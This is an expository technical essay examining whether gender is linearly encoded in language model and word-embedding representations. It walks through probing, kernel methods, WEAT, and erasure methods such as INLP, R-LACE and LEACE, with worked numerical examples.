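# Is gender encoded in a linear subspace of language model representations?

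## What it means for a concept to lie in a linear subspace

Language models compute with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A model first turns the words of a text into vectors, and whatever it has learned about the words' meaning must be encoded in those numbers. Training sets the numbers, and no programmer decides what any of them stands for, so researchers who want to know how a model represents a concept have to look for it after training.

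The linear representation hypothesis is a popular guess that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, or to a few directions together. Researchers hold stronger and weaker versions of it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces part of its appeal to a 2013 finding that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". If gender is a direction, linear algebra is enough to find, delete or change it, which could help keep a hiring system from taking an applicant's gender into account.

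*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) presents the most direct challenge to the guess that gender is encoded in a linear subspace. The researchers tried to remove a male/female label from word vectors with a range of linear and nonlinear methods, but each time some other classifier could still recover it. Interpreting this result requires some formal tools and care about what "gender is linear" could mean.

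### From words to vectors

A representation is the vector a model assigns to a word, a text or a position in a text. The oldest kind still used in gender research is the static word vector. GloVe, a method from 2014, gives each word in its vocabulary one fixed vector, so "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. BERT, a model from 2018, computes a vector for each position in a text based on the surrounding words. It also adds an artificial position at the start, and researchers often use the vector at that position to represent the whole text.

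At each layer, a large language model computes a vector called the hidden state for each token (a word or a piece of one). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define it as the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks transform each position separately. In the models they studied, these vectors have several thousand coordinates.

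To predict the next word, the model compares its final vector for the context with a stored vector for each possible word. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the vector of a context x and γ(y) for the stored vector of a word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)), where λ(x)ᵀγ(y) is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore a linear function of the context vector, which is one reason to expect linear structure in the last layer. As Lee and colleagues stress, the formula describes only that layer and does not guarantee linear structure in earlier ones.

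### Subspaces, projections and probes

A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat through the origin. To delete a line from a set of vectors, one subtracts from each vector its component along that line. This operation is called orthogonal projection. If w is a unit vector (length 1) along the line, its matrix is P = I − wwᵀ, where I is the identity matrix.

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component of x along w is the dot product 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2w, which is (1.2, 1.6), leaves Px = (0.8, −0.6). The vector (5, 5) lies five units further along w than x does. Its component along w is 7, and subtracting 7w, which is (4.2, 5.6), also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Vectors that differed only along w are now identical, so any later computation gives the same result for both. To delete k dimensions at once, we stack k perpendicular unit vectors as the rows of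 a matrix W and use P = I − WᵀW. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* concentrates on k = 1.

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from representations. For a representation x, a linear probe computes wᵀx + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. It predicts "female" if the result is positive and "male" if it is negative, so its boundary is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. A nonlinear probe can have a curved boundary. It is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one or more intermediate layers.

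A flexible probe may reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples, so high accuracy is less informative than it looks. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, describes a control that retrains the probe on shuffled labels and measures how much accuracy it loses. Linear probes tend to lose a lot and nonlinear probes less, which suggests that nonlinear probes succeed partly by memorising. Accuracy on words or texts absent from the training data is therefore a better measure.

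### Three things "gender is linear" can mean

The reading claim is that a linear probe can predict the gender label from the representation. The removal claim is that some linear subspace, much smaller than the whole space, contains all the representation's information about gender, so no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better than guessing once that subspace is deleted. The steering claim is that moving a representation along a direction changes the gender in the model's output. Park and colleagues illustrate steering with LLaMA-2 and the words "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king". When they added increasing multiples of a male-to-female vector to the context's representation, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

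They also distinguish three senses of "linear", but they replace removal with the claim that the differences within word pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "queen" and "king" share a common direction. Such a direction can exist whether or not removing it would remove all information about gender.

The reading claim does not imply the removal claim, as a small example shows. Suppose two words labeled male sit at (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two labeled female sit at (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). A probe with w = (1, 0), which uses only the first coordinate, classifies every word correctly. Deleting that direction moves the male words to (0, 1) and (0, 2) and the female words to (0, −1) and (0, −2). A new probe on the second coordinate still classifies every word correctly, because both coordinates carried the label and the original probe needed only one.

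Deleting the diagonal line, w = (0.71, 0.71), works better in this example. The projection sends one male and one female word to (0.5, −0.5) and the other two to (−0.5, 0.5), so no probe can recover the label. Sometimes no such line exists. Suppose the male words are at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and both female words are at (−1, 0). The first coordinate separates them perfectly. Deleting it leaves the male words with a second coordinate of 1 or −1 and the female words with 0. No single cut-off separates those values, so a linear probe fails to sort all four words, but a rule that labels a word male when the square of the coordinate exceeds one half makes no mistakes. To remove the label completely, the deletion would have to send the male and female words to the same points, and no choice of line does that here. The reading claim is therefore true of these four words, but the removal claim is false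 unless one deletes the entire plane.

Whether a concept can be recovered therefore depends on which classifiers are allowed. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) call a label "guarded" relative to a class of classifiers if none of them beats always guessing the most common label. A related condition, linear guardedness, holds when no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the representation. Loss here is a graded penalty, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, rather than a count of wrong answers, so a representation can meet one condition but not the other. In the example with the squared coordinate, deleting the first coordinate achieves linear guardedness because the two groups then have the same average. But a cut-off at one half still gets three of the four words right, which beats guessing, and the squaring rule gets all four,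 so the deletion does not remove the concept.

Noise can also make the best direction for reading a concept differ from the best direction for steering it. Suppose the average female vector differs from the average male vector by (2, 2), and the vectors within each gender vary more in the first coordinate (variance 4) than in the second (variance 1), with no correlation between the two. A good probe gives more weight to the less variable coordinate. The standard formula, Fisher's discriminant, divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights in the proportion 0.5 to 2, although the difference between the averages is still (2, 2). Sadeghi and Becker tested the effect of this in three current models. They built a continuous range of directions from the discriminant to the difference of averages and used each both as a probe and as a push on the hidden state, holding fixed how much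 the push disturbed predictions on unrelated sentences. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. These tests covered truthfulness and sentiment, not gender, but the geometry is not specific to those two concepts.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make a related point without any data. If we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by ten and adjust the rest of the network to undo it, the model behaves exactly as before. The first coordinate of any difference between two states becomes ten times larger, but a probe's weight on that coordinate must become ten times smaller to give the same scores. So although a probe and a steering vector are both stored as lists of d numbers, they are different mathematical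 objects. Treating one as the other requires assuming a notion of length and angle that the model's training did not fix. Orthogonal projection requires the same assumption.

Some evidence suggests that a model can hold information about gender without acting on it much. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, added male or female sign-off names to requests for workplace documents. The names left a detectable trace inside the model but did not change the replies in the ways that hedges and tag questions did. The comparison is limited because the paper used GPT-4 by default to study behaviour but examined the internals of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

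Steering a concept without removing it is easier to document. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a simple method called mean matching on Llama-2-7B, which aligns the average of the converted states with that of the target gender. After conversion, the model preferred words of the target gender in 81.4% of states. Newly trained probes could still recover the original gender from the converted states 93.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for unconverted states. Accuracy may have risen because the conversion itself left a trace that depended on the starting gender.

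### Kernels, or how to be linear somewhere else

The rule "square the second coordinate" is nonlinear in the original vectors. It becomes linear if one adds the square as another coordinate, and kernel methods do this systematically. A feature map Φ turns each vector x into a longer vector Φ(x) of quantities computed from x, and a linear method works on Φ(x). A kernel κ computes the dot product of two such vectors, κ(x, y) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(y), directly from x and y.

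The degree-2 polynomial kernel is the easiest to write out in full. In its simplest form it is κ(x, y) = (xᵀy + 1)². With two inputs the expansion is

1 + 2x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + x₁²y₁² + x₂²y₂² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂,

which is the dot product of two vectors with six features each:

Φ(x) = (1, √2·x₁, √2·x₂, x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂).

For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), computing (x·y + 1)² directly gives (5 + 1)² = 36. Adding up the products feature by feature gives the same result, 1 + 6 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 12 = 36. The direct calculation saves little work when the vectors have two coordinates, but it saves a great deal when they have several hundred, because there are then tens of thousands of pairwise products.

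A linear rule on the six features compares a weighted sum of them with a cut-off. If all the weight is on x₂², the boundary in the original plane is a pair of parallel lines, which correctly classifies the awkward example above. Equal weights on x₁² and x₂² alone give a circle, and other weights give ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas. A flat boundary in feature space can be curved in the original plane because the features include squares of the inputs.

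The Gaussian kernel, also known as the RBF kernel, is κ(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). It measures how close two vectors are, equalling 1 when they are identical and falling towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate controlled by γ. When x and y are single numbers, the kernel can be rewritten as exp(−γx²)·exp(−γy²)·exp(2γxy), and the last factor expands into an infinite series in powers of xy. Each power contributes a feature, so the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. These features never need to be computed, because the method uses only an N × N table of similarities between the N data points.

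The feature space that a kernel defines is called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Erasure can be done there too, by finding the direction that predicts gender and projecting it out. This allows a weaker version of the removal claim: gender may not fit in any linear subspace of the original vectors, but it does fit in a subspace of the right feature space. This is roughly the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis, which *Kernelized Concept Erasure* tested. Each kernel and each setting of γ defines different features, so "nonlinear" here covers a large family of possibilities.

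### Erasure as a way of locating a concept

Concept erasure means changing representations so that a concept can no longer be predicted from them, while keeping the other information. Engineers want it for fairness, and researchers use it to infer where the concept was encoded. Ravfogel and colleagues illustrate this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure* with vectors that describe laptops. If an operation makes the laptops' colour unpredictable but leaves their other properties as predictable as before, we can reasonably say that it has identified colour within the space. We can then learn the structure of the concept from the operation's geometry.

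In practice, a researcher chooses a kind of operation, fits it to labelled vectors and applies it. The researcher then trains a new probe, called an adversary, from scratch on the altered vectors. Reusing an old probe would be a poor test because deleting the direction it relied on always breaks it, even if the label can still be recovered from another direction, as in the example where both coordinates carried the label. Finally, the researcher checks how much the operation damaged other information in the vectors, since replacing every vector with zeros would also defeat every adversary.

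If an adversary recovers gender from unseen examples, the erasure was incomplete, but the failure of every adversary tried is much weaker evidence that it was complete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in its review of probing that low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to extract it. Even a complete erasure shows only that deleting the subspace was sufficient, and a smaller subspace may have been enough. In the first example, deleting the diagonal erased the label, and deleting the whole plane would have erased it too. An erasure experiment also does not show that the model was using the deleted information. Belinkov raises this objection to probing in general, and it applies here because the classifier used to test the erasure is also separate from the model.

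### What the gender label marks

All of these tests need a label for each vector, and studies of gender nearly always use two, male and female. Gender is not binary, and Ravfogel and colleagues call the binary labels a major limitation of their work in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. The survey *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015) raises a further objection, that many sociolinguists regard gender less as a fixed attribute than as something people do through social conventions.

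The word "gender" also has several meanings in the study of language. Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes, which may have little to do with people and can have more than two values. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) gives the example of Worrorra, which has masculine, feminine, terrestrial, celestial and collective nouns. Referential gender is the gender of an actual person the text is about. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, whether or not the word refers to an actual person. In "Every son loves his parents", an example from *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), "son" is masculine although it refers to no particular person. Stereotyped association is a link between a word and a gender that isn't part of the word's definition. "Nurse", for example, can mean a man or a woman, but it tends to appear in text alongside references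 to women.

Studies of "gender" in language models draw on different items from this list. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) places eight word pairs, such as man/woman and father/mother, into 340 sentence contexts, so its label is mainly lexical. For biographies, the label is the gender of the person described. Lee and colleagues cite two studies of gender, one that turns "king" into "queen" and another that looks at sentences about a nurse, and argue that a linear result for one is not evidence about the other.

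In the word-vector experiments, the gender labels were themselves defined by a linear direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe and measured how far each one lies along the difference between "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards one end male-biased and the 7,500 furthest towards the other female-biased. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* uses the same dataset and reports that a linear classifier predicts the label with over 99% accuracy before any erasure. Because a cut-off along a single direction defined the labels, the claim that a linear classifier can read gender is close to true by construction for these words, and the 99% should carry little weight as evidence about gender. The way the labels were made does not determine what gender information remains after that direction is removed.

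Two-valued labels also limit what a study can show about the number of dimensions. The difference between two groups' averages is always a single direction, while the averages of three groups generally span a plane. A study with only male and female labels will therefore find one direction of average difference however the model represents gender, and it cannot show whether vectors for nonbinary people would fall between the two groups or off the line joining their averages.

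## Evidence from word pairs: a gender direction in word embeddings

The match between "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" suggests that other word pairs that differ mainly in gender may share the same direction. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, looked for such a direction in word2vec embeddings, which are static 300-dimensional word vectors, trained here on Google News. The title refers to a stereotype in these vectors, where "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They wanted to remove such stereotypes while keeping the gender of words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition.

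### Finding the direction

They started from ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male. The differences within these pairs are not parallel. "Man" is also a verb and an exclamation, different pairs come with different stereotypes, and word counts in any finite corpus are noisy. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They subtracted each pair's average from both of its members and computed the matrix

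C = Σₙ (1/|Dₙ|) Σ_{w in Dₙ} (w − μₙ)(w − μₙ)ᵀ,

where Dₙ is the n-th pair and μₙ is its average. With two words in a pair, each w − μₙ is plus or minus half the difference dₙ between them, so C = ¼ Σₙ dₙdₙᵀ. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning. Dividing a component's eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variance it explains.

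Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then C has 4.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the first component is the horizontal axis and explains 90% of the variance. This result depends on centring within each pair. Ordinary PCA on the two differences would first subtract their average, (3, 0), leaving (0, 1) and (0, −1). That would remove what the pairs have in common and make the vertical axis the first component. The paper's text describes PCA on the difference vectors, but according to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a library that reimplements the method, the original code centres within pairs.

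In word2vec, the first component explained most of the variance in the ten pairs. With ten random directions in 300 dimensions, the variance explained would decline much more gradually from one component to the next. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) extends this comparison to vectors trained on Wikipedia, using pairs of random words and pairs of one gendered and one random word as controls. It concludes that there is "roughly one important gender direction" and that the rest of the subspace looks random. The first component is less dominant in a small study by Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, where it explains about 48% of the variance and the first five together explain nearly 80%.

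The result also depends on how researchers pair the words. van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, replicated an experiment that keeps the same gendered words but shuffles their partners, matching "he" with "mother", for example. The variance then usually spread more evenly over the components. The first component no longer separated male words from female ones, and "she" and "his" were both at the same end. This makes sense, because subtracting "he" from "she" cancels what the two pronouns share, while subtracting "he" from "mother" leaves the difference between a pronoun and a noun.

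These percentages describe only the defining pairs, and a direction that the pairs share may not hold all the gender information in other words. There is some evidence that the direction is useful beyond the pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupation words onto the difference between "she" and "he" and found a correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations were. The projections also had a correlation of 0.81 with those from GloVe vectors. This supports the reading claim, that a direction can predict gender, but does not settle the removal claim.

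### Deleting the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues then deleted the first component, a unit vector g, from every word that they did not class as gendered by definition, and rescaled the result to length 1:

w ← (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

They called this step neutralize. The next step, equalize, makes the members of a pair such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" identical except along g, where their values are equal and opposite. A neutralized word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both. Crowdworkers judged 19% of the top 150 she/he analogies stereotyped before the two steps and 6% after. Scores on three standard tests of word similarity and analogy changed by less than half a point.

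Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remains after the deletion, which barely changes how similar most words are to each other. A rough calculation shows why. The component along g had an average size of 0.08 across 327 occupation words, and for two words with components of that size, the deletion changes their dot product by only 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 before rescaling. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The deletion matters more for some strongly gendered words that otherwise have little in common. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender component.

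Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled the rest as male- or female-biased by their original position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They ran k-means, an algorithm that groups points without using labels, on the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. The two clusters matched the gender labels for 92.5% of the words after debiasing, compared with 99.9% before. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words. It predicted the labels of the other 4,000 with 88.88% accuracy after debiasing and 98.25% before, compared with 50% for guessing.

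They found the same problem in GN-GloVe, a set of word vectors trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users can then drop. Clustering was 85.6% accurate, and the SVM was 96.53% accurate.

The clustering result suggests that the remaining gender information is linear, even though the SVM that detected it is nonlinear. With two centres, k-means assigns each word to the nearer one, so the boundary between the clusters is a hyperplane, and this flat boundary sorted 92.5% of the words correctly after the deletion. The assumption that one dimension is enough failed, but a linear subspace with more dimensions could still work. The labels came from a direction close to the one that the method deletes, so the SVM must have relied on other coordinates that are correlated with it.

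### Measuring association with WEAT

Another way to look for leftover gender is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair ideas. WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female names. Each target word w gets the score

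s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B,

where the cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. The effect size d is the average score in X minus the average score in Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores in both sets together. If career words average 0.10, family words average −0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.10, then d = 1.6. It cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation of the combined scores is always at least half the gap between the two averages.

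The p-value is the fraction of random regroupings of the target words into two equal-sized sets that give a larger difference than the observed one. In GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found d = 1.81 for male and female names against career and family words. They found 1.06 for mathematics and arts against male and female terms, and 1.24 for science and arts.

The WEAT effect size d needs careful interpretation after debiasing because it is a ratio, and can stay large even if deleting the gender direction shrinks every score by the same factor. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also warns that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

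Kresin and colleagues used WEAT to test whether deleting more components would remove the remaining gender associations in GloVe, word2vec and FastText, another set of static vectors. The average projection onto the gender direction fell almost to zero after they deleted the first component, as expected, because the deletion targets the direction along which they measured. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they deleted more components. Deleting any single component alone made little difference. Each additional deletion moved the words further from their original positions and tended to change their nearest neighbours more.

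### A kernel version of the method

The method may have left gender information behind because it was limited to linear subspaces. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*. They called the original method's assumption, that gender bias in word embeddings may be represented as a linear subspace, the linear subspace hypothesis. They then built a nonlinear version of the method to compare with the original, which it reduces to when the kernel is linear.

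Their version uses kernel PCA, which carries out PCA in a kernel's feature space. It replaces each defining word wᵢ with its features Φ(wᵢ), subtracts each pair's average there, and looks for the directions of greatest variance. Even in an infinite-dimensional feature space, each of these directions is a weighted sum of the defining words' features:

Vₖ = Σᵢ αᵢᵏ Φ(wᵢ).

Computing the weights requires only the eigenvectors of a centred matrix of kernel values between the defining words, which is 20 × 20 for ten pairs. The component of any other word w along Vₖ is βₖ(w) = Σᵢ αᵢᵏ κ(wᵢ, w), a weighted sum of w's similarities to the defining words.

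Subtracting these components from Φ(w) gives a point in the feature space, and there may be no word vector with exactly those features. A vector whose features match the point, exactly or nearly, is called a pre-image. Vargas and Cotterell proposed a way to approximate one, but for most of their experiments they avoided the problem by correcting the similarities between words instead:

κ̃(z, w) = κ(z, w) − Σₖ βₖ(z)βₖ(w).

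The earlier projection example shows that this works in the linear case. The vectors (2, 1) and (5, 5) have a dot product of 15 and components of 2 and 7 along the deleted direction, so the corrected value is 15 − 2 × 7 = 1. Projection sends both vectors to (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with itself is also 1. WEAT, nearest-neighbour counts and SVMs can all work from similarities, so none of them needs a pre-image.

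Vargas and Cotterell neutralized every word, including words gendered by definition, and left out the equalize step. They tried Gaussian, sigmoid and Laplace kernels, polynomial kernels up to degree four, and several mixtures. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but adds up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of their squares. Besides WEAT, they repeated two of Gonen and Goldberg's tests. In the first, they measured the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours. They also repeated the SVM test on the 5,000 most biased words.

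| Test | Before removal | Linear | Gaussian | Sigmoid | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **word2vec** | | | | | |
| WEAT, career/family | 1.622 | 1.327 | 1.321 | 1.319 | 1.311 |
| WEAT, math/arts | 0.998 | −0.540 | −0.755 | −0.754 | −0.024 |
| WEAT, science/arts | 1.159 | 0.288 | 0.271 | 0.269 | 1.110 |
| Profession correlation | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| Gender classification accuracy | 0.974 | 0.702 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.720 |
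| **GloVe** | | | | | |
| WEAT, career/family | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |
| WEAT, math/arts | 1.162 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 0.095 | 0.999 |
| WEAT, science/arts | 1.281 | −1.074 | −1.114 | −1.112 | −0.522 |
| Profession correlation | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Gender classification accuracy | 0.978 | 0.757 | 0.754 | 0.753 | 0.914 |

The linear and Gaussian versions perform about equally well. Each leaves a WEAT effect size closer to zero than the other in three of the six tests. Their classification accuracies differ by 1.4 percentage points on word2vec and 0.3 on GloVe, and the version with the higher accuracy on word2vec has the lower accuracy on GloVe. The Laplace kernel gives inconsistent results. It almost eliminates the math/arts association in word2vec but hardly reduces the science/arts association, and on GloVe a classifier can still predict gender with 91.4%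 accuracy.

Vargas and Cotterell's paper gives too little attention to its negative effect sizes. On GloVe, the linear method changes the science/arts effect size from 1.281 to −1.074, a large association in the opposite direction. The paper uses a one-sided test, so the resulting p-value of 0.985 counts as no significant bias. But that p-value also means that only about 1.5% of random regroupings would give a difference that low. The deletion seems to have reversed the association rather than removed it.

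Vargas and Cotterell's linear method also left less gender information in word2vec than Gonen and Goldberg found. The same type of classifier reached 70.2% accuracy instead of 88.88%, and only one of the three WEAT associations, career/family, remained significant, while Gonen and Goldberg still found all three. Vargas and Cotterell do not explain the gap. It may be related to neutralizing every word, or to the number of components they deleted, which they do not report.

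### What the comparison supports

Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well. More specifically, their results show that moving the original method into a kernel feature space brought no consistent improvement, which is some evidence against the idea that the method failed because gender is encoded nonlinearly.

The linear and kernel methods perform equally well, but this does not show that a linear subspace contains all the gender information. Removing all of it would lower classification accuracy to about 50%. The lowest accuracy in the table is 70.2%, so neither the linear method nor any kernel version removed all of it. This suggests that the methods perform equally well because they miss the same information.

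Vargas and Cotterell limited their conclusion to their own kernel extensions and wrote that a better nonlinear technique may well exist, although they had not found one. This caveat is reasonable because PCA ranks directions by how much the defining pairs vary along them, which need not match how well the directions predict the gender of other words. Using a kernel does not change this. Ten pairs yield at most ten directions, all built from the same twenty words, however many dimensions the feature space has. Ravfogel and colleagues later tested kernels with a different approach, partly because Gonen and Goldberg had already cast doubt on the PCA method.

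The kernels may also have been less nonlinear in practice than their formulas suggest. For vectors of length 1, the Gaussian kernel equals exp(−2γ)·exp(2γ xᵀy), which is nearly linear in the ordinary dot product when γ is small. Sigmoid and polynomial kernels can flatten out in the same way. On the math/arts test in word2vec, the Gaussian, sigmoid and all three polynomial kernels gave effect sizes of −0.754 or −0.755, as expected if they were all nearly linear. Only the Laplace kernel, which does not depend on the dot product in this way, behaved differently. This explanation is only a guess, and Vargas and Cotterell's report that varying the kernel settings had little effect would count against it if they tried large values of γ.

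The 70.2% figure also doesn't measure the most that a linear deletion could remove. Optimal linear erasure is a fairer test of the linear subspace hypothesis because it chooses the subspace by what a linear classifier can use, rather than by the variance among a few word pairs.

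## Evidence from linear erasure: what one direction can and cannot hold

Bolukbasi and colleagues took their gender direction from ten word pairs. Later linear erasure methods use thousands of labelled vectors to learn which directions to delete, aiming to stop any linear classifier from predicting the label. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP, 2020) deleted dozens of directions to remove gender from GloVe vectors, while R-LACE (2022) needed only one. The proof behind LEACE (2023) then showed that deleting one direction is enough for any two-valued label, whatever the label means, which limits what we can conclude about gender from the number of directions INLP and R-LACE deleted.

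### Deleting one classifier after another

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced INLP in *Null It Out*. Each round trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the current representations, then uses orthogonal projection to remove the component of every representation along the classifier's weight vector. The classifier then gives all the representations the same score. A new classifier may still find gender in the remaining directions, so the rounds continue until new classifiers do no better than guessing. With a two-valued label, each round removes one direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so n rounds remove an n-dimensional subspace.

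Ravfogel et al. (2020) ran 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection on GloVe vectors for male-biased, female-biased and neutral words. A linear SVM's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace.

That conclusion assumes that the number of INLP rounds measures the size of the gender subspace. That number may instead reflect how INLP picks its directions, because deleting a direction that predicts gender well may not remove much of the gender information.

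### Optimising the deletion directly

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proposed R-LACE, which searches for the projection that most damages the best linear classifier. They wrote the problem as a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀPxₙ)).

Here xₙ is a representation, yₙ is its label, θ is the classifier's weight vector and P is a projection that deletes k dimensions. The function g⁻¹ turns a score into a prediction, and ℓ is the loss. The algorithm adjusts θ to lower the loss and P to raise it.

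This is hard to optimise over projections because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. In two dimensions, averaging the matrix that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both coordinates. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set, the Fantope, which contains all such averages. It consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to D − k, where D is the number of dimensions. The projections in this set have D − k eigenvalues equal to 1 and k equal to 0.

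The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Hold P fixed and change θ slightly to lower the loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and change P slightly to raise the loss.
3. Replace P with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

In practice, the final matrix was close to a true projection.

On the GloVe words from *Null It Out*, deleting one direction with R-LACE lowered the accuracy of a linear gender classifier from 100% to almost 50%, and deleting more directions made no difference. With INLP, accuracy was still above chance after 20 directions, and deleting up to ten principal components computed from the word pairs barely changed it. The single R-LACE deletion also cut three WEAT effect sizes roughly in half, from between 1.57 and 1.69 to about 0.8. The correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and human judgements fell only slightly, from 0.399 to 0.392.

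Ravfogel and colleagues contrasted this result with the INLP paper's hypothesis that capturing gender takes many directions. The result seems to show that gender is one-dimensional, at least for linear classifiers.

### Why one direction is always enough

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every class has the same average vector. The theorem covers losses that are convex in the linear score wᵀx + b, including the logistic loss and the hinge loss of SVMs. Let z be 1 for female and 0 for male, let p be the share of female vectors, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the female and male average vectors.

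Suppose first that both groups' average vectors equal μ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Both groups have the average score wᵀμ + b, so the linear predictor does no better than one that gives every vector this score. Therefore, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor.

For the converse, suppose that the best linear predictor under the logistic loss is a constant. It must give every vector the probability p of being female. If we now move w slightly away from zero, the gradient of the expected loss is

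E[(p − z)x] = p(1 − p)(μ₀ − μ₁).

Unless the averages are equal, a small step towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, which contradicts the assumption that the constant was best.

The same difference appears in the covariance between the representation and the label:

Cov(x, z) = E[xz] − E[x]E[z] = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀).

Linear guardedness, equal averages and zero covariance are therefore equivalent. Applying a matrix P to x changes the covariance to P·Cov(x, z), so P achieves linear guardedness exactly when it sends μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. For a two-valued label, the covariance is a single vector, so deleting one direction always suffices. A label with k values requires deleting at most k − 1 directions.

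This argument applies to any binary label on any set of vectors. If we tossed a coin for each word in GloVe, the average vectors for heads and tails would differ slightly by chance. If we then removed that difference, no linear predictor of the coin tosses could beat a constant on those words. Algebra therefore guarantees a one-dimensional "gender subspace" in this sense, so finding one is not evidence about how the model organises gender.

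The experiments still measure things the theorem leaves open, such as how much other information the deletion destroys and whether a direction fitted on some examples works on others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on image embeddings from four models. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the face images used to fit the erasure, as the theorem requires, but 0.538 to 0.554 on new ones.

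### Why INLP deletes so many directions

INLP deletes the weight vector of a good classifier, which usually points in a different direction from μ₁ − μ₀. An example from Belrose and colleagues shows the drawback. It has four equally likely points, with female vectors at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and male vectors at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for both female points and −1 for both male points, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (−1, 1).

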